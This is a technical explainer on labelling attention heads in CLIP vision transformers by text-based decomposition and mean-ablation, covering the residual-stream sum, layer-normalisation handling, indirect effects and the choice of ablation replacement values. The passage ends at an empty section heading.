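# Labelling the attention heads of vision transformers by ablation and text-based decomposition

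## What is an attention head in a vision transformer, and what does a label claim about it?

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of pieces, much as a language model treats a sentence. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gathers information from across the image and adds it to a running description. Researchers have given some heads names such as "colour head", "shape head" and "counting head". Most of the evidence for these names comes from two methods. Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures how the prediction changes. Text-based decomposition isolates the contribution and searches for sentences that account for how it varies from image to image.

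### One image, from pixels to a single vector

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, and kept it as close as they could to the transformers already used for text. The smallest of their models, with patches 16 pixels wide, cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its pixels, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector. These vectors are the image's tokens. Because attention by itself ignores order, the model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid. The position embeddings start training with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, patches that lie close together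 have similar position embeddings.

The model adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, to the 196 patch tokens. The class token starts as the same vector for every image, and its final state serves as the model's summary of the whole image.

The 197 tokens then pass through the layers. Every layer has two parts. In the attention layer, tokens take in information from one another. In the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

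$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

Here $Z^{l}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens after $l$ layers, and MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the attention layer. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step before each part.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyses small language models, calls the running state of a token the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is just the starting vector plus the output of every earlier layer. The final state of the class token in a 12-layer model is therefore a sum of 25 terms: the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Without this sum, it would make little sense to ask how much one component contributes to the result.

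Attention heads also matter because only they move information between tokens. The class token starts out identical for every image, and an MLP processes one token at a time, so anything in the final vector that is specific to an image must have reached the class token through an attention head. MLPs can transform that information before or after it moves.

### What one head computes

Consider a single head and its effect on the class token. The head computes a query vector from the class token and a key vector from every token, the class token included. It compares the query with each key by a dot product, and a softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head also multiplies every token's vector by a matrix of its own. Its output is the weighted sum of these transformed tokens:

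$$\text{output of head } h = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{h} \, W^{h} z_i$$

The vector $z_i$ is the state of token $i as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{h}$ is the attention weight on that token, and $W^{h}$ is the head's matrix, which is fixed after training. The attention weights change with every image. The head repeats this computation for each of the other tokens, using a different set of attention weights each time.

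People usually say that a head "reads" from the tokens with large weights and "writes" the sum into the residual stream. In the smallest model, the matrix reduces each token from 768 dimensions to 64 and then expands the result back to 768, so the head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream.

In textbook descriptions, a layer joins its heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look dependent on each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, although heads in later layers read a residual stream that already includes the outputs of earlier heads.

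In the formula, the weights $\alpha$ determine which tokens the information comes from, and the matrix $W$ separately determines what information moves and in what form it arrives.

### CLIP and the joint space

A person cannot interpret a final vector of several hundred numbers by reading it. In the original ViT, a classification layer converts it into scores for a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), connects the vector to language instead.

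CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, which is a vision transformer in the versions discussed here. Training on batches of captioned images increases the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and decreases its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Comparing images with texts this way requires their vectors to be in the same space, called the joint space, so a learned matrix $P$ projects the class token's final state into it.

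This arrangement lets the model classify images into categories it was not specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives an example with a picture from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The program puts each class name into the phrase "a photo of a ...", encodes the 100 phrases and the picture, and ranks the classes by similarity. "Snake" comes first with 65.31%, then "turtle" with 12.29% and "sweet pepper" with 3.83%. The program computes these percentages by multiplying the cosine similarities by 100 and applying a softmax. The gap between snake and turtle therefore corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of only about 0.017, so a component can change such a prediction by adding a little to the image vector.

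Ablation experiments on CLIP usually measure zero-shot accuracy, the share of images that this procedure classifies correctly. OpenAI reports that CLIP matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the ImageNet photograph collection without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

The joint space can also be used to label individual heads. The final state of the class token is a sum and the projection $P$ is linear, so $P$ can be applied to each head's term separately. The result is a vector in the same space as the sentences, so a single head's contribution can be compared with a sentence such as "a photo of something red". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) bases its method on this observation. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP because an ordinary image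 classifier has no text encoder with which to make the comparison.

### The models and the names of their heads

This report refers repeatedly to three sizes of vision transformer. In a model's name, the letter stands for Base, Large or Huge, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. The dimensions come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Gandelsman and colleagues measured the accuracies on ImageNet.

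| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of residual stream | Patches (224 × 224 image) | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 196 | 70.22% |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 256 | 75.25% |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 16 | 512 | 1,280 | 256 | 77.95% |

L22.H1 means layer 22, head 1, counting both from zero. ViT-L/14 has layers 0 to 23, each with heads 0 to 15, so L22.H1 is the second head in the next-to-last layer. Where a paper counts layers from one, this report renumbers them from zero.

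A head's number identifies it only within one set of trained weights, so a label for L22.H1 in one ViT-L/14 is no evidence about L22.H1 in another. Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random starting values. There is also more than one set of CLIP weights. Gandelsman and colleagues used models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that OpenCLIP models, trained on up to two billion pairs, improve differently with scale from OpenAI's despite identical architectures, and gives the training data as a key reason.

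### What "colour head" can mean

Calling L22.H11 a colour head can mean either of two things, and papers in this field do not always distinguish them.

One claim is that the head's output varies with colour. This means that, across many images, differences between the vectors the head adds line up with differences in the images' colours. Text-based decomposition addresses this claim. Its algorithm, TextSpan, picks the sentences that best account for the variation in the head's output.

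The other claim is that the model's predictions about colour depend on the head. If so, replacing the head's output with zero, or with its average over many images, will make the model worse at telling red from blue. Only this kind of intervention, called an ablation, can test the claim.

A label's claim about what a head writes can be true even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that head. This can happen when several heads write similar information. In the lists that Gandelsman and colleagues publish for ViT-L/14, the top descriptions are mostly colours for at least four heads (L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10 and L22.H11). If several heads write about colour, removing one may not change the answer. It can also happen when a head affects competing captions equally. A zero-shot prediction is the caption most similar to the image, so a head that adds equal amounts to the similarity scores of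 "a red car" and "a blue car" has no direct effect on the choice between them, however much its output varies.

The reverse is also possible. A head in an early layer might pass on features that later heads turn into information about colour. Its own output would match no colour sentence, but removing it would ruin the colour predictions. Removing a head might also damage all of the model's predictions, including those about colour. So a fall in colour accuracy is weak support for the label "colour head" until someone has checked that accuracy on other kinds of prediction falls less.

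### Why an attention map settles neither claim

The easiest way to study a head is to draw its attention weights over the image as a heatmap, which shows where the head gathers information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the weights to compute the average distance across the image over which each head gathers information. They found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth.

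Attention maps do not show what heads write. Suppose two heads both put nearly all their weight on the breast of a robin. One head's matrix $W$ may produce a vector that tracks the colour red, and the other's may produce a vector that tracks the texture of feathers. Their maps would look the same, however carefully drawn, because $W$ does not appear in them. Elhage and colleagues described this separation between where a head attends and what it writes.

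The weights can even be misleading about how much each token contributes. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a token with weight 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as much as a token with the full weight of 1.0 and a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this effect in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large attention weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors were so short. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for that marker but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the cancellation occurs mostly with special tokens and punctuation. BERT processes text, so these numbers may not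 hold for images. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead of the weight. This corrects the amounts but still leaves out the vector's direction, which is what a label like "colour" is about.

By the late layers of a vision transformer, a patch's token has absorbed information from many other patches, so a large attention weight on the token at the robin's breast is not a large weight on those pixels alone. Tokens mix in this way in every deep transformer, but it is easy to forget when looking at a heatmap over a photograph. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) cites this mixing as a reason to treat attention maps as qualitative visualisations and not as measurements.

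Gandelsman and colleagues tested how well different heatmaps pick out the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. A heatmap of raw attention weights classified 65.67% of pixels correctly as object or background, while a map of how much each patch contributes towards the text for the object's class reached 75.21%. The second map uses the class name as well as the transformed vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors. Still, the higher accuracy is what one would expect if the vectors carry information that the weights lack.

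An attention map is computed with every head in place, so it doesn't measure how much the model depends on any one of them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how early studies took attention patterns as explanations, critics showed that this assumption fails, and the field moved towards intervening on heads directly. But *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention weights are still widely used to debug models. Some work now uses both methods, as separate steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) extracts attention maps for every layer and head, then goes through the heads, setting weights to zero and computing the model's loss.

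## How is an image representation split into one contribution per head?

CLIP's image encoder returns one vector per image, and hundreds of attention heads contribute to it. To check a label such as "colour head", a researcher needs to isolate that head's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues (ICLR 2024) do this by rearranging the encoder's equations, without training anything new. Their only simplification is in how they treat normalisation.

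### Unrolling the layers

Each layer adds an attention output and an MLP output to the tokens, so after the first layer they are

$$Z^{1} = Z^{0} + \mathrm{MSA}^{1}(Z^{0}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{1}(\hat{Z}^{1})$$

The second layer starts from $Z^{1}$ and adds two more terms, leaving these three as they are. After $L$ layers there are $2L + 1$ terms. CLIP keeps only the class token's column, written $[\,\cdot\,]_{cls}$, and multiplies it by the projection matrix $P$. Since $P$ applies to each term separately, the image representation $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ of an image $I$ is

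$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^{0}]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{cls}$$

For ViT-L/14, with 24 layers, this comes to 49 vectors in the joint space. The first one is the same for every photograph.

The encoder is still nonlinear, because each attention output depends, through the softmax, on the outputs of all earlier layers. The equation records what each layer added for one image, and those contributions vary between images. It would also hold for a network with random weights, so the fact that the terms sum to the representation is not evidence that any of them is meaningful.

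### From layers to heads and tokens

Each attention output is itself a sum over heads and over the tokens that each head attends to. Gandelsman and colleagues give every combination its own term:

$$x_i^{l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,x_i^{l,h}$$

Here $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the image representation by attending to token $i$. (The equations count layers and heads from one, so the head named L22.H1 has $l = 23$ and $h = 2$.) ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 such vectors per image. Adding up the 257 vectors that belong to one head gives that head's direct contribution:

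$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}$$

That leaves 384 head vectors, 24 MLP vectors and the starting vector. Each has 768 coordinates, the same number as a sentence's vector. Each head's matrix passes everything through 64 dimensions, so its contributions over any number of images stay within a 64-dimensional part of the joint space, apart from a shared constant that comes from normalisation.

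A head's score for a sentence $t$ is the dot product of $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$ with the sentence's vector. Dot products distribute over sums, so the scores of all the terms add up to the score of the whole image vector. CLIP uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the two vectors. If the text vectors are scaled to length one, the caption with the highest summed score is still the one CLIP picks, because the image vector's length is the same for every caption.

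Researchers still used this split in 2026. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to the 384 heads of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) builds on the same sum to interpret the heads' weights without images. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* automates the decomposition for other vision transformers.

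### A worked example with two heads

Suppose the joint space has only two dimensions, the text vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the one for "cat" is (0, 1). For one photograph, head A of the encoder contributes (0.6, 0.1), head B contributes (0.1, 0.4) and all other components together contribute (0.1, 0.1).

| Part | Vector | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
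| Head A | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

The total has length 1, so 0.8 and 0.6 are also the cosine similarities, and "dog" leads by 0.2. Head A adds 0.5 to that margin, and head B subtracts 0.3. Subtracting A's vector from the total leaves (0.2, 0.5), which changes the answer to "cat". Subtracting B's vector instead leaves (0.7, 0.2), which increases the lead for "dog" to 0.5. The remaining components raise both scores equally, so they don't affect the choice.

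A head's contribution to a margin depends on which captions are being compared, even though the vector the head writes stays the same. If we add the caption "puppy" with the text vector (0.8, 0.6), head A contributes 0.54 to that caption's score. A then adds only 0.06 to the margin of "dog" over "puppy", compared with 0.5 to the margin of "dog" over "cat".

### Layer normalisation

So far the derivation has left out layer normalisation, an operation that brings a vector to a standard scale:

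$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2} + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the asterisk means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

The encoder normalises the tokens before each attention layer and each MLP. The decomposition still holds because it sums the outputs of these layers. The only change is that a head's formula contains the normalised token instead of $z_i^{l-1}$.

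Many versions of CLIP also normalise the class token after the last layer, just before the projection. That step acts on the finished sum, and dividing by $\sigma$ isn't linear: normalising two vectors separately and adding the results doesn't give the normalised sum. Gandelsman and colleagues deal with this by rearranging the formula:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2} + \epsilon}}\right] * x \;-\; \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2} + \epsilon}} - \beta\right]$$

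They run the image through the encoder, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat them as constants. The first bracket becomes a fixed rescaling of each coordinate, which they absorb into $P$. The second becomes a fixed vector, which they divide equally among the terms $c_{i,l,h}$, so each head in ViT-L/14 receives 1/384 of it. The terms then add up exactly to the encoder's output for that image.

The equal division is a convention, and any other would give the same total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, treat normalisation in a similar way and note that most of the added terms are constant biases. Such biases cancel in any experiment that subtracts an average over many images.

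Treating $\sigma$ as a constant causes a more serious problem, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the residual stream, including every head's output. A head could write exactly the same vector for two images and still get a smaller contribution for the second, just because other components wrote more. Removing the head from the running encoder would also change $\sigma$, which would rescale all the other contributions. Elhage and colleagues express the same reservation, saying that layer normalisation can be merged into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

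The toy example can show the size of such an effect, since cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole vector much as normalisation divides by $\sigma$. Removing "everything else", which contributed nothing to the margin, leaves the vector (0.7, 0.5), with a length of about 0.86. If the divisor stays frozen at 1, the score for "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the margin stays at 0.2. If the divisor is recomputed, the margin grows to 0.233 and the score for "dog" rises to 0.814, even though the removed part had been adding to that score.

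Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this effect in models that predict the next word. When they replaced a head's output, the score of the correct word (its logit) changed by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

provided that no later component reacted to the replacement. $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on the score. With the toy numbers, the first term is +0.130 and the second is −0.116, which gives the rise of 0.014 in the score for "dog".

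Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, and replacing the output with its average did so on 98.75%. Across many layers and several models, the rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they caution that this figure is an indication rather than a precise measurement.

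Freezing the statistics probably distorts CLIP's zero-shot predictions less than it distorts the exact size of a head's contribution. A change in $\sigma$ multiplies all the image-dependent terms by the same factor, which cannot by itself change which caption has the highest cosine similarity. Only $\beta$ keeps its size, so the ranking can change only through the balance between $\beta$ and the other terms.

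### Direct contribution and indirect effect

The vector $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$ is called a direct contribution because it contains only what the head itself adds to the final class token. Later layers also take the head's output as input, so it can change what they add. The decomposition leaves out this indirect effect.

In the toy example, suppose that an early head E detects fur and writes this to the patch tokens. Many layers later, head A reads those tokens and writes (0.6, 0.1) to the class token. E writes nothing to the class token, so its direct contribution is (0, 0). If we remove E from the running model, A no longer detects fur and writes, say, (0.1, 0.1). The total becomes (0.3, 0.6), and the prediction becomes "cat". Removing E lowers the margin by 0.5, but the decomposition lists that amount under A, because it correctly records which head wrote the vector but not which heads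 the prediction needed.

Every head in ViT-L/14 produces 257 output vectors, one for each token, but only the class token's vector enters the sum. The head's outputs for the 256 patch tokens can affect the result only indirectly, through later layers. The direct contribution may therefore leave out almost everything a head in layer 3 does, but it omits less for heads nearer the end of the network. It should be a fairly complete account of a last-layer head's role, because only the last MLP and the final normalisation follow that head.

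A component's direct contribution can also be larger than the effect of removing that component. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons in language models delete information that earlier layers wrote, by reading it and writing its negative. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a score, and a later one that depends on it adds $-0.7x$. The first component's direct effect is $x$, but setting its output to zero also removes the $-0.7x$, so the score falls by only $0.3x$.

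Part of the indirect effect can be recovered by unrolling the equations one step further. The token $z_i^{l-1}$ that a head reads is itself a sum of earlier outputs, so the head's contribution splits again according to which earlier component supplied the material. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for MLP neurons, the individual hidden units of an MLP. They call the result a neuron's second-order effect: what it adds to the image representation by way of all later attention heads. It is a sum with one term for every token $i$ and every head $h$ in a later layer $k$, and each term has the form

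$$\left(\alpha_i^{k,h}\,p_i\right)\left(P\,W^{k,h}\,w\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$ and $w$ is the direction in which it writes. The second bracket depends only on the trained weights, so the image enters through the activations and the attention weights. The formula follows the neuron's output through what later heads move, but ignores how it might change where those heads attend.

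These neurons have negligible direct effects but large second-order effects. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations in the running model, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to later components compensating for the loss.

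For labelling heads, this means that a head's contribution often carries information that an MLP computed earlier. If L22.H11's contribution encodes colour, the decomposition shows that colour information reaches the final vector through this head, but another part of the model may have computed it.

### Splitting by image position

Summing the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ by token instead of by head gives one vector for each position $i$, which is what all heads in all layers contribute by attending to that position. The dot product of this vector with a sentence's vector measures how far the position moves the image representation towards the sentence. Computing it for every patch gives a heatmap. The class token also attends to itself, which produces a term that belongs to no patch, but Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing this term with its average lowers the accuracy of ViT-L/14 only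 from 75.25% to 74.38%.

These heatmaps can be used to test whether the terms carry meaning, which the algebra alone can't show. They separated objects from backgrounds better than raw attention weights did, with 75.21% of pixels correct. To turn a heatmap into an outline, Gandelsman and colleagues first subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, which removes whatever a patch adds regardless of the sentence. They then counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object.

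The outlines reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 54.50. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages the result over object and background. The best earlier results in the comparison were 70.27% of pixels labelled correctly and an mIoU of 47.47. CLIP was not trained to outline objects, so meaningless contributions would be unlikely to produce such a result.

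In their later work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues observed that heatmaps of direct contributions tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object and miss some of the rest. In that comparison, heatmaps built from neuron activations covered more of the object and had a slightly higher mIoU (59.0 against 58.1).

Each heatmap adds up all the heads, so a good outline supports the heads as a group but doesn't show whether any single head has a clear role. To examine single heads, Gandelsman and colleagues kept heads and positions separate and drew a heatmap for one head and one sentence at a time. In one example, the sentence "Photo taken in Paris, France" matches the contribution of L22.H13 to a photograph's representation, and the patches responsible are those showing the Eiffel Tower. They present these maps as illustrations and don't measure how often the highlighted region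 fits the sentence.

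## Which layers does mean-ablation show the prediction to depend on?

Many of the vectors in the decomposition may hardly affect the prediction, and there is little point in labelling heads that make no difference to it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore started with ablation, replacing parts of the sum with fixed vectors and measuring how far zero-shot accuracy fell.

### Zero or the average

Zero-ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean-ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of images. The toy example from the previous section shows how the two can give different results. In that example, head A contributes (0.6, 0.1) to "dog" and "cat", head B contributes (0.1, 0.4), and everything else contributes (0.1, 0.1), so "dog" leads by 0.2.

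Suppose A's average over many photographs is (0.2, 0.2). Mean-ablating A gives (0.4, 0.7), which changes the answer to "cat". Zeroing A also changes it to "cat", by the same margin, because A's average is the same for both animals.

Now suppose that B writes (0.1, 0.4) for every photograph. Its average is that same vector, so mean-ablating B changes nothing, while zeroing B raises the margin for "dog" from 0.2 to 0.5. B matters a good deal by the zero-ablation test, but it pushes every image towards "cat" by the same amount and so carries no information about any particular photograph.

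Any head's contribution to an image $I$ splits into its average and a remainder:

$$c(I) = \bar{c} + \delta(I)$$

Zero-ablation removes both the head's average contribution $\bar{c}$ and the part that varies from image to image, $\delta(I)$, while mean-ablation removes only $\delta(I)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in language models trained to reason, draws the same distinction. A label such as "colour head" is a claim about $\delta(I)$, so mean-ablation is better suited to testing it. Mean-ablation also keeps most of the head's share of the normalisation term, which zero-ablation would remove.

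### MLPs and the class token

Gandelsman and colleagues used three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the two-billion-pair version of LAION. They averaged each component's direct contribution over the ImageNet validation set and measured accuracy on the same set. They replaced contributions with these averages only in the final sum, so every layer still read the true outputs of the layers before it.

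One test replaced all the MLP terms at once. A second replaced what the heads contribute when the class token attends to itself, and a third replaced both together.

| Model | Unchanged | All MLPs replaced | Class-token term replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

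Replacing the MLPs lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. ViT-B/16 does slightly better with both replacements than with only the MLPs replaced, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) repeats the test on four OpenCLIP models, using averages over a batch of images. Replacing the MLPs lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Replacing all the attention layers lowers it to between 0.03% and 0.18%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This collapse would be guaranteed if the replacement were made while the encoder was running, since only attention brings image-specific information to the class token. But the paper's derivation implies that the replacement applies to each layer's direct contribution to the final vector. If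 so, the MLP contributions still vary between images, and the collapse shows that they are almost useless for classification by themselves.

The same paper reports a loss of 0.3 to 0.7 points from mean-ablating the initial class token. This is odd, since that token is the same vector for every image and replacing it with its mean should change nothing. Normalisation may explain the loss, because it rescales even a constant vector differently for each image.

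### Attention layers, from the front and from the back

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the first attention layer's direct contribution with its mean across images, then did the same for the first two layers, and so on. Accuracy changed little until the replacement reached the last four layers, then fell sharply. In ViT-L/14, the first 20 attention layers contain 320 of the 384 heads, and removing the image-specific part of all 320 heads' direct contributions lowers accuracy only slightly.

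In another experiment on ViT-L/14, they measured this by replacing all the MLPs and all but the last four attention layers with averages, and projecting each remaining head's contribution onto 60 directions taken from text descriptions. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 74.12% when only the MLPs were replaced. Replacing the 20 early attention layers and applying the projection therefore lowered accuracy by 1.35 points in total. The projection is mild, because each head's output occupies only about 64 dimensions to begin with.

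Ablating from the front tests whether the last four layers are enough, but not whether they are necessary, because earlier layers might also write the same information. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* tests necessity by mean-ablating six models from the last layer backwards. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy drops quickly to zero once the last few layers are ablated, so both tests show that CLIP's prediction depends on its last layers.

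The layers that the prediction depends on differ between vision transformers. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, behaves like CLIP. But in four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy declines gradually and reaches zero only after more than half of the layers are ablated. MaxViT, the deepest of the four, loses very little accuracy when its last four layers are ablated. The paper suggests that ImageNet training leads models to store useful features redundantly across layers. The four-layer cut-off applies to CLIP, and other models need their own.

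Labelling can therefore concentrate on layers 20 to 23 of ViT-L/14. These layers contain 64 heads, a sixth of the total, and Gandelsman and colleagues label only these. A label for the direct contribution of a head in layer 5 would describe a vector that has almost no effect on the classification.

### Why the early layers are not dispensable

In these experiments, the late heads still read tokens that the early layers had fully processed, so the results don't show that ViT-L/14 could do without its first 20 attention layers or its MLPs. Ablating direct contributions doesn't measure the effect of a head like the fur detector in the toy example, which acts only through later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

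The MLPs also act mainly through later heads, via their neurons' second-order effects. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues found that ablating these effects does the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. The same pattern appears in the larger ViT-L/14.

A small drop under this kind of ablation therefore means that a component contributes little directly to the final vector. Removing heads from the running model is a different experiment and can give different results.

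### How much the replacement value matters

Every ablation replaces what it removes with something else, and the replacement can do damage of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this damage "spoofing" and separates it from "deletion", the loss of information about the input. Only deletion measures what the component was contributing. Spoofing may happen because the replacement value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or because it pushes later layers into states that never occurred in training.

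To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{A}(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction for input $X$, $M_{A}(X,a)$ is the prediction with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any excess damage must come from spoofing. The heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a language model, were tested on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the least possible damage was 33.0% of the damage under mean-ablation and 11.1% of the damage under zero-ablation. On this task, most of the apparent importance of a typical component came from the replacement value.

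Some recent vision transformers have registers, extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch and hold global information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) ablated these tokens rather than heads. They replaced the registers after every layer of the running model and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. For a small DINOv3 model, zeroing the four registers cut ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages gave 62.1%, and both random noise with matching statistics and registers from other images gave 62.0%. Accuracy on this task therefore depends on having something that looks like a register in those positions, but hardly on which image the register came from.

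Mean-ablation is sensitive enough to show a loss when a component carries information specific to the image. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as low as when they replaced it with zeros.

Sometimes it makes little difference whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or with its average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school maths problems. Performance falls by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* gave a reason to prefer zeros. Mean-ablating two quite different groups of heads lowered a score from about 60 to about 50 in both cases, so the results did not distinguish the groups. *Extracting Interpretable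 Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) favours averages, because zero-ablation required keeping more components when cutting a model down to the parts one task needs.

Spoofing is a smaller worry for the CLIP results above. No later layer takes the replacement as input, so it can't cause abnormal states downstream. The replacement only adds a fixed amount to each caption's score, the same for every image apart from normalisation. That could still favour some classes over others, and a better constant than the average might lose less accuracy. If so, the one to three points lost by replacing the MLPs overstate how much ImageNet classification depends on their direct contributions.

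### The average depends on the images

Mean-ablation removes only what varies across the reference images, so the choice of those images affects the result. In the toy example, A's average over mixed photographs was (0.2, 0.2), and replacing A flipped the answer. Over photographs of dogs alone, A's average might be (0.55, 0.1). Replacing A would then give (0.75, 0.6), so the answer would stay "dog" and A would look unimportant. A head that separates photographs from drawings would write nearly the same vector for almost every ImageNet picture. Mean-ablation with ImageNet averages would barely change its output, even though the head might be crucial on a collection of sketches.

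The number of images seems to matter much less than their content. Parodi and colleagues varied the reference set for their register averages from 100 to 5,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. Very small sets are a problem because an average over a batch of $D$ images still contains $1/D$ of the contribution it is supposed to remove. That share is negligible over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so it makes little difference that Gandelsman and colleagues computed their averages and accuracies on the same images.

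### What ImageNet accuracy can miss

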